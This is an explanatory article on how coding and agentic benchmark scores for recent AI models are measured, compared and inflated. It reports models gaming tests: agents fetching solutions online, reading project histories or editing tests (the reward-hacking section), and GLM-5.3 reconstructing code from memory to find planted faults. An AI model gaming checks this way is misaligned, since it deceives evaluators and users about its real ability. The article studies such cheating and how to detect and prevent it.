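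According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, HumanEval helped define the state of the art in mid-2023. Small tasks no longer separate the best models. On SvelteBench, an independent developer's test of small web components, 39 models had scored 100% by December 2026. Google's Gemma 4 31B was one of them, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.9%, Kimi K3 97.8% and GLM-5.2 96.7%. These differences are almost no help in judging which model is the better programmer.

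Contest problems are harder. The problem statement specifies the input and output exactly, and the model must write a complete program that is correct and fast enough on hidden inputs. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro solved 93.5% of LiveCodeBench problems and reached a rating of 3206 on the contest site Codeforces, according to SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型*, a dashboard of models. Very few human contestants are rated that high. But contest programs are short and self-contained, whereas programmers at work mostly change large programs that other people wrote.

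SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, kept 500, and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Newer benchmarks have longer tasks, such as the open-ended projects in FrontierSWE, which take from hours to dozens of hours.

### One SWE-bench task

A typical SWE-bench task, django-11099, comes from the web framework Django and is titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checks each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so Django accepts "anna" followed by a newline.

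The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django from before the fix. It has to find and correct the pattern that two classes in `validators.py` use. The human programmer's fix, called the gold patch, replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string.

The harness then runs two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Here, such a test would submit a username with a trailing newline and check that Django rejects it. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix. For example, one would check that Django still accepts the username "anna". The model solves the task only if every test passes.

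### pass@1 and averages over several runs

A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If it succeeds in c of n runs, its pass@1 on that task is c/n, the estimated chance that a single attempt works. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With one run per task, the score is the share of tasks the model solved. A label such as avg@3 means the tester ran each task three times and averaged the results.

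Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model succeeds in 2 of 5 runs, its pass@1 is 40%, but its pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 90%. Pass@3 is a reasonable measure for someone who can check all three answers and keep the best. It greatly overstates how often a user who asks once will get working code.

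A model's pass@5 score can be much higher than its average over five runs. On ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, Moonshot reports an average of 29.8 and a pass@5 of 39.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Developers don't always give the number of runs. In its card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai states the harness, temperature, time limit and context length for the coding test DeepSWE, but not how many times it ran each task.

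### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose the problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue didn't mention. For instance, one task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention this name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the human programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three. The last 7 had other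 flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The tests for those problems can be passed, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could be too lenient.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. CAISI measured Claude Mythos Preview at 89.6% on its version of the benchmark, which has 489 problems. Even if all 11 missing problems were flawed, the limit would be 85.5%, so the model almost certainly passed some flawed problems. A model can do this by correctly predicting the choices the project's programmers made, or by reproducing those choices from its training data.

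Developers sometimes change tests they find faulty. Z.ai removed some of the anti-cheating checks in SWE-Marathon, another coding benchmark, because they could reject valid programs, and had a language model inspect the programs instead. This may well have made the score more accurate, but an outsider now needs Z.ai's version of the checks to reproduce the score.

### Contamination

SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue did not. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

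OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach according to their answers. All three models reproduced a fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the new pattern with `\Z` when given only the ID of the username task described above.

This is strong evidence that the three models had seen some of the problems during training, but weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated. OpenAI published selected examples and did not say what share of the fixes each model could recite. It did not test any Chinese open-weight models.

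The best outside evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from the security firm Irregular, as reported in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular planted faults in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that can reproduce the original code can find a planted fault by comparing the two versions. In some of these runs, GLM-5.3 had already found the fault and used the reconstructed code only to confirm it. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

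### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

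Some of the flaws raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Overly strict tests lower scores, so there is no simple way to correct a published score for both effects.

The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This roughly matches OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' commit histories.

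### GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus

In its launch post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks. It described the model's agentic coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. The post gives a SWE-bench Pro score of 62.1, compared with 58.4 for GLM-5.1. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the 3.7-point improvement even if none of the tasks were broken.

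CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases the new program passes, so partly working programs earn partial credit.

| Model | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
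| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |

CAISI measured all of these figures itself. Those for GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 come from its May evaluation, and the rest from its July one.

GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI gives no PortBench score for Opus 4.7, but the versions before and after it both scored about 60, so it would be surprising if Opus 4.7 had scored anywhere near GLM-5.2's 42. Z.ai's comparison with Claude is therefore very probably wrong for this kind of work. It also looks too favorable to GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 is 12 points behind Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Opus 4.6.

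CAISI supports the other claim only because it counts cyber tasks as coding. On the two software tests alone, the scores of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are too close to rank one model above the other.

### Is contamination the explanation?

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 18 on PortBench, which CAISI calls uncontaminated. This suggests that public tests overstate GLM-5.2's coding ability. The difference could be explained by Z.ai having trained on SWE-bench's answers when Anthropic had not.

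The other rows of the table make this explanation less convincing. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same two scores as GLM-5.2. It may be contaminated too, since GPT-5.2 was, but the similar scores could also mean that cheaper models are worse at rewriting a whole program than at repairing a small fault. GPT-5.5 scores 6 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points above it on PortBench, so the two tests evidently measure different abilities, even among leading closed models.

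The result also depends on which Claude model is compared with GLM-5.2. When one test is much easier than the other, odds of success are easier to compare than point differences. On SWE-bench Verified, the public test, the odds are 87.1/12.9 ≈ 6.8 for Opus 4.8 and 75.3/24.7 ≈ 3.0 for GLM-5.2, a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio is also about 2.2 on PortBench, the private test, so by this measure GLM-5.2 is no further behind Opus 4.8 there. Against Opus 4.6, the ratio rises from about 1.2 on the public test to 2.1 on the private one. These comparisons are rough because PortBench gives partial credit.

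The harness could also affect the scores. CAISI ran every model in a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, with a limit of one million weighted tokens per PortBench task. DeepSeek reports 80.6 for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, 7 points more than CAISI measured. GLM-5.2 might gain as much in a better harness, but it would need to gain far more to match Opus 4.8 on PortBench, and Opus 4.8 would probably gain something too. CAISI doesn't state how often each model reached the token limit, which would most affect models that reason at length.

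The difference in the kind of work probably explains much of the pattern, and contamination may explain some of it. Outsiders could check for contamination by prompting GLM-5.2 about SWE-bench tasks, as OpenAI did with the closed models, or by testing it on bugs reported after its release.

Outsiders can't check PortBench itself. In its May evaluation, CAISI promised an in-depth description of the benchmark, but the July report gives only a few lines and omits the number of tasks. The error margins suggest that the test is small. V4 Pro's scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.438, so their standard deviation can't exceed √(0.438 × 0.562) ≈ 0.496. A standard error of 0.054 then implies at most (0.496 / 0.054)² ≈ 84 independent tasks, if CAISI calculated it in the usual way. Outsiders also can't judge whether the choice of programs and languages favours some models.

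Keeping the PortBench tasks private protects them better from some developers than from others. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers but used cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the tasks have passed through outside servers only in those tests. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them.

### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by publishing only the tests on which its model does well. V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, but only level with the older GPT-5 on CAISI's suite. CAISI chose that suite in advance, but its chart comparing the two sets of benchmarks is also selective, because it includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lags.

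In Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the benchmark. K3.1 Pro scores 75.5 on DeepSWE, just ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but on ProgramBench, another coding test, it scores 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scores 65.0. Moonshot published both results. The DeepSWE scores alone would have suggested that the two models were about equally good at coding.

### Newer outside results

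No PortBench scores for Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 appear to be public. The assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covers only cyber capabilities. Outsiders have tested the newer models' coding in other ways.

The firm Proximal ran GLM-5.3 on FrontierSWE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.3 had a "dominance score" of 78%, and Fable 5 had 88%. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 codes better than its predecessor. The score seems to depend on which competitors are in the ranking. Z.ai reported a score of 74.4 when it launched GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, but the GLM-5.3 model card lists 67.5 for GLM-5.2.

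Cloutier and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on four benchmarks, of which only DeepSWE tests software engineering. They report that K3 may score above Fable 5 on their average of the four, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this preference to Anthropic's better tools, and also note that developers can easily raise public scores by building training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark.

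The main outside result for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Agent Arena, a ranking that estimates how well models serve people in real work sessions. It uses signals such as a user's confirmation that a task is done, complaints, corrections and failed commands. IT之家 reports that in early November 2026 K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, both overall and in coding, and 13th among all models. Its overall estimate was 5.1% better than the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3, and drew on more than 17,500 sessions. Memorised answers help little because users bring their own tasks, but users can't always tell whether code that seems to work is correct.

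### In-house benchmarks

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 improves on GLM-5.2 by 50% on Z.ai Code Bench, an in-house benchmark that outsiders can't run. The model card doesn't give either model's score, so the improvement could be from 20 to 30 or from 60 to 90. It also omits the number of tasks and the harness.

The claimed improvement is at least plausible. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's score rose by 45% on DeepSWE (from 46.2 to 66.9) and by 19% on NL2Repo, and more than doubled on SWE-Marathon. These tests are public and others can repeat them, so they are better evidence of progress than Code Bench.

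Moonshot discloses more about its two in-house coding benchmarks because it publishes the scores, including competitors':

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (17 October) | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (in-house) | 77.1 | 76.1 | 61.7 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 (in-house) | 61.2 | 51.5 | 45.5 |

K3.1 Pro does better against both competitors on Moonshot's own tests than on DeepSWE. Moonshot may have tuned the model on these tests during development, or the tests may cover the kinds of work Moonshot trains it for. Moonshot does report a result where its model loses, with K3.1 Pro scoring 61.2 on Code Bench 3.0 and GPT-6 Astra scoring 66.5. An outside firm could check Moonshot's numbers without releasing the questions by running the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publishing the scores.

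## Agentic scores

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a tool call, such as a command. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time, tokens or turns. A grader, usually a program, then checks what the agent produced.

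An agentic score measures a model together with its harness, tools, budget and grader, and the same weights can pass or fail depending on that setup. Suppose the task is to repair a web server that won't start. The model reads the error log, finds that another program is using the server's port, stops that program and restarts the server. A harness that shows only the first 100 lines of the log could hide the error, and a five-minute limit could end the run before the restart. A grader that checks only whether the server is running would pass an agent whose server returns only error pages.

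### How much the harness matters

Terminal-Bench gives good data on harnesses because its makers have run several models in two of them. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, each task has its own computer environment, a solution written by a person and tests that check the result. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists these scores:

| Model | Its maker's harness | Terminus 2 |
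|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 80.4 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 74.6 ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 ± 2.9 | 70.3 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 ± 2.7 | 66.1 ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 ± 2.7 | 74.4 ± 2.6 |

Terminus 2 is the benchmark team's own simple harness. Five of the six models scored higher in their maker's harness than in Terminus 2, though most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 8 points lower in Google's harness. Opus 4.8 leads Gemini 3 Pro by almost 13 points when each runs in its maker's harness, but the two are level in Terminus 2. For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and harness.

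A model can have different reported scores even in the same harness. In its card for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI reports a score of 84.6 for Opus 4.8 on the same version of the test and attributes it to a run by Artificial Analysis in Terminus 2. That is 10 points above the benchmark team's result in the same harness. Different time limits or effort settings could explain the gap, but neither source gives enough detail to tell.

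The scores for GLM-5.1, an older Z.ai model, are similarly puzzling. Z.ai reported 66.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code, and the Hugging Face user zRzRzRzRzRzRzR later changed the figure to 69.0. The benchmark team measured 58.7 ± 2.4 in Claude Code on version 2.1, which should have been easier. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. The two results come from different versions of the test, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap suggests that Z.ai's settings were more generous.

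### The settings behind GLM-5.3's scores

Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 has 16 benchmark rows and unusually detailed footnotes. Outsiders ran or scored three of the rows. These are the settings that Z.ai gives for 11 of the others, with a dash where it gives none:

| Test | Harness | Context | Limit per task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code | – | 6 hours | – |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Code | 400K | 10 hours, 600 turns | 3 |
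| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 400K | 6 hours | – |
| NL2Repo | – | 1M | – | – |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 1M | – | – |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Code | 1M | – | 3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Code | 1M | 4 to 8 hours | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | – | 300K | – | – |
| CyberGym | Claude Code | – | no time limit | 1 |
| ExploitGym | Claude Code | – | 2 or 6 hours, adjusted for speed | 1 |
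| ExploitBench | Claude Code | – | 300 rounds | 3 revisions, combined |

For AutomationBench, Z.ai states only the version, and ProgramBench has no footnote.

When an agent's history fills the context window during a long task, the harness has to shorten the history or end the run. Z.ai says it used a "context management strategy" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but doesn't describe it. It also doesn't explain why some tests had a context limit of 400,000 tokens and others a million. A developer could try both limits and publish the better result, though there is no evidence that Z.ai did.

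Agentic scores also depend on how failed runs are counted. In PostTrainBench, the agent has to improve a small language model through further training. If a run produced no score, Z.ai entered the small model's score from before that training instead of zero. This follows the official rule, but it gives an agent some credit for a run that crashed.

Scores in the same row may come from different harnesses. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 and 82.7 in Claude Code. In the new model card, Z.ai compares GLM-5.3's 88.2 in Claude Code with GLM-5.2's 81.0 in Terminus 2, a difference of 7.2 points. The improvement within Claude Code is 5.5 points.

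Several other scores for GLM-5.2 also changed between the two cards, although its weights did not:

| Test | GLM-5.2's card | GLM-5.3's card |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 31.7 |
| ProgramBench | 63.7 | 9.5 |

The ProgramBench score of 9.5 is for tasks "almost solved", a stricter measure than the one behind the 63.7. For SWE-Marathon, the new card uses version 1.1 of the test, and the higher score for GLM-5.2 makes GLM-5.3's improvement look smaller. The change on PostTrainBench makes the improvement look larger, since GLM-5.3's 39.8 is 8.1 points above the new figure for GLM-5.2 and 5.5 above the old one.

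### Rules against cheating

An agent can pass a test without doing the work by finding the solution online, reading it in the project's version history or editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Terminal-Bench found several cases on the leaderboard for version 2.0, most often involving agents that had fetched solutions from the internet. It now scores such runs as zero and requires a full record of every successful run.

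As a precaution on CyberGym, Z.ai deleted all files related to Git, the program that stores a project's history, and let the agent reach only a short list of websites needed to install tools. On NL2Repo, in which the agent writes a whole project from a description, Z.ai used fixed rules and a language model to check for forbidden downloads.

Z.ai also altered one of PostTrainBench's official checks, much as it did for SWE-Marathon. The check searched the agent's code for signs that the agent was calling another company's model instead of training its own. Z.ai says the search also flagged agents that used OpenAI's software library to query a model on the same machine, which the rules allow. Z.ai removed the search and had a language-model agent inspect the code instead.

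This is a reasonable fix, since many programs use OpenAI's library for local models. But a language model may miss a violation that the old check would have caught, and Z.ai doesn't report how many runs each method rejected. If Z.ai published the agents' code, anyone could run both checks on it and compare the results.

### The rows that outsiders ran or scored

The three rows with outside involvement are FrontierSWE, GDPval-AA and Toolathlon Verified. GLM-5.2's card had more outside testing of long tasks than GLM-5.3's. According to SemiAnalysis, the PostTrainBench team and the firm Abundant AI ran two tests for GLM-5.2 that Z.ai ran itself for GLM-5.3. Proximal ran FrontierSWE for both models.

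GDPval-AA covers professional work in 44 occupations, and Artificial Analysis runs it for every model. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, which CAISI also uses, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Z.ai's card lists GLM-5.3 at 1769 and GLM-5.2 at 1508, so the newer model should win about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 is at 1743, so GLM-5.3 should beat it in 54% of comparisons.

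This is the best evidence in Z.ai's card that GLM-5.3 is a much better agent than GLM-5.2, because the same outside party tested both. Three weeks earlier, Moonshot quoted ratings for five of the same models, all within 6 points of those in Z.ai's card.

Toolathlon Verified consists of routine tasks that need several tools, such as a calendar and a spreadsheet. Z.ai got its scores through the benchmark's official evaluation service and averaged three runs. GLM-5.3 scored 73.0, above GLM-5.2's 59.9 but below Kimi K3's 76.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 74.1. Moonshot's card lists the same scores as Z.ai's for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies probably used the same official results, since separate runs would rarely match to the decimal.

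Z.ai ran Agents' Last Exam itself, graded it with the official software, and claims the best open-source result, with 28.5 for GLM-5.3 against 27.6 for Kimi K3. The two models are effectively tied, because the test has 105 tasks and a lead of 0.9 points is about one task. Moonshot AI quotes 28.3 for Kimi K3 from the official leaderboard, which would reduce the lead to 0.2 points.

Both open models also score higher than Fable 5 on this test, but Moonshot notes that the leaderboard marks 40% of Fable 5's tasks as "downgraded". Anthropic's service presumably passed those tasks to a weaker model. The low score fairly reflects what a customer gets, but it is weak evidence of how capable Fable 5 is.

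eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes two of the security scores that Z.ai's table lists under Fable 5 to Mythos 5, a different Anthropic model.

### A time limit adjusted for speed

ExploitGym is a security benchmark with 869 tasks, and Z.ai reports how many a model completes within two hours and within six. For each run, Z.ai calculated how long the model would have needed to write its text at a standard speed taken from Artificial Analysis, then added the time spent on everything else, such as running tools. The speed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3.

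Six hours are 21,600 seconds, so before any time for tools GLM-5.3 can write 115 × 21,600 ≈ 2.5 million tokens and Kimi K3 only 0.86 million:

| Model | Tokens in 2 hours | Tasks | Tokens in 6 hours | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.83 million | 105 | 2.48 million | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 million | 36 | 0.86 million | 70 |

GLM-5.3 completes nearly three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 in two hours and nearly twice as many in six. GLM-5.3 can generate about as many tokens in two hours as Kimi K3 can in six, so comparing those two results gives each model a roughly equal token budget. GLM-5.3 is still clearly ahead on that basis, completing 50% more tasks (105 against 70). Kimi K3 gained more from the extra four hours (34 tasks against 25), so it might narrow the gap further with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

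Whether the adjustment is fair depends on the question being asked. A fast model is more useful to someone with a deadline, and the adjustment removes that advantage from the score. It also removes the effect of accidents, such as a busy server on the day of the test.

A six-hour time limit is a poor choice for measuring the weights, because speed depends heavily on who runs the model and on what hardware. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about 8 tokens a second on Moonshot's standard service for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, and about 50 on its faster one. At those speeds, the same model could generate about 173,000 tokens in six hours on the first service and 1.08 million on the second. Because the weights are open, anyone who can afford faster hardware can change the result by running the model faster.

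A token limit would avoid this problem, but a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. Evaluators could report the number of tasks completed at several token limits, along with the cost. Z.ai at least published the speeds it used, which are needed to convert its results.

### Terminal-Bench 3.0: from 4.6 to 28.3

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains. Many involve programming, but others require a mathematical proof, a mechanical part or a set of processed medical claims. The program that grades the work runs in a separate container, so the agent can't tamper with it. The agent has internet access, and the Terminal-Bench team simply instructs it not to look for solutions.

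The team measured GLM-5.2 at 5.1%, close to Z.ai's figure of 4.6%. Z.ai reports 28.3% for GLM-5.3, so the number of tasks solved in an average run rose from about 3 to about 21. With 74 tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points, so the 24-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. MindStudio reports that Kimi K3 scored 17.4% in the same table.

The rise is unusual even for GLM-5.3. Because the tests differ so much in difficulty, the table compares odds of success, treating each score as a share of tasks solved:

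| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 times |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 2.6 times |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 times |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 1.8 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 times |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 1.3 times |

One explanation is that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that succeeds in 4.6% of attempts gets each step right about 97.0% of the time, because 0.970¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An agent that succeeds in 28% of attempts gets each step right about 98.7% of the time. Cutting the rate of mistakes from 3.0% to 1.3% would then be enough to produce the whole rise. This calculation is rough because real agents can often correct their mistakes, and it doesn't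 explain why scores on Agents' Last Exam, which also has long tasks, rose so little.

The other explanation is that Z.ai trained for this kind of task, or for these specific tasks. Shaw (2026) published the *Terminal-Bench 3.0* dataset on 13 July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which left time to tune the model against it. Training on similar tasks would be legitimate, but the gain might not carry over to other kinds of work.

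Outside results suggest that the improvement is real. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the next version of the benchmark, lists GLM-5.3 at 41.8 ± 3.2 in Claude Code, between Fable 5 (44.5 ± 3.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3 ± 3.8). These three scores are too close to rank, because the ± covers only variation between runs, and with 66 tasks the choice of tasks adds an error of about 6 points.

The scores of 28.3 and 41.8 are for the same model on different versions of the benchmark, so the increase doesn't show progress. The Terminal-Bench team removed 8 tasks, fixed others and gave every task a limit of eight hours. Even if GLM-5.3 had failed all 8 of the removed tasks, its 21 successes would be only 32% of the remaining 66. The other 10 points must come from the repairs or from differences in settings, such as Z.ai's cap of 600 turns. Z.ai had allowed ten hours per task, so the new time limit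 is unlikely to explain the increase. Z.ai also helps pay for the leaderboard runs, but so do OpenAI and Anthropic.

Version 4.0 reuses most of the public tasks, so it can't show whether GLM-5.3 was trained on them. A better test would run GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on tasks written after August 2026, in a harness other than Claude Code and with the same token budget. If the gain were general, it would persist in that test and appear in all seven domains rather than only in programming.

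Controlling the budget matters because GLM-5.3 used 8.7 billion tokens in its run on version 4.0, compared with 4.4 billion for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5 billion for GPT-6 Astra. It was still more efficient than its predecessor on Z.ai Code Bench, an in-house test. According to SemiAnalysis, which gives the scores that Z.ai left out of the card, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the test with about 75,000 output tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 completed 23.4% with 96,000.

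### Other outside tests of agents

In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines agentic and other tests. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a more specialised test of tax work, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, just below GPT-6.1 Sol at 22%, while Kimi K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%. GLM-5.3 came second on Snorkel AI's tests of financial work (21.2%) and insurance work (30.4%).

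Kimi K3 does very well at programming with Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 57 of 63 runs, the same as Fable 5 and one fewer than Claude Opus 5. A model can evidently score near the top on well-specified programming tasks and still fail at most tax work.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It runs the agent on many software tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

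p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the probability of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success declines with task length. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's, and agents are usually several times faster than people.

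The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists few open-weight models. METR added DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in the first half of 2025, gpt-oss-120b in August, Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November, and no others up to May 2026. According to secondhand figures, Kimi K2 Thinking has a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

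That estimate comes from METR's original set of tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, so horizons from the two sets aren't strictly comparable. The original estimates were also fragile. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it completed none of those that take two to four hours.

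A second try helps a cheap open model match an expensive one only if it can solve some of the tasks it failed the first time. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in two tries is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If it always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest, a second try adds nothing. The forum user louismegatron used METR's data to argue that trying twice would usually be enough, but withdrew the argument after looking at individual tasks. On tasks beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded.

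### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested the same model in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed leading US models, including the older GPT-5 and Opus 4, on agentic software and security tasks. The clearest conflict with Moonshot's figures is on SWE-bench Verified, where Moonshot reported 71.3, according to VentureBeat, and CAISI measured 56.2.

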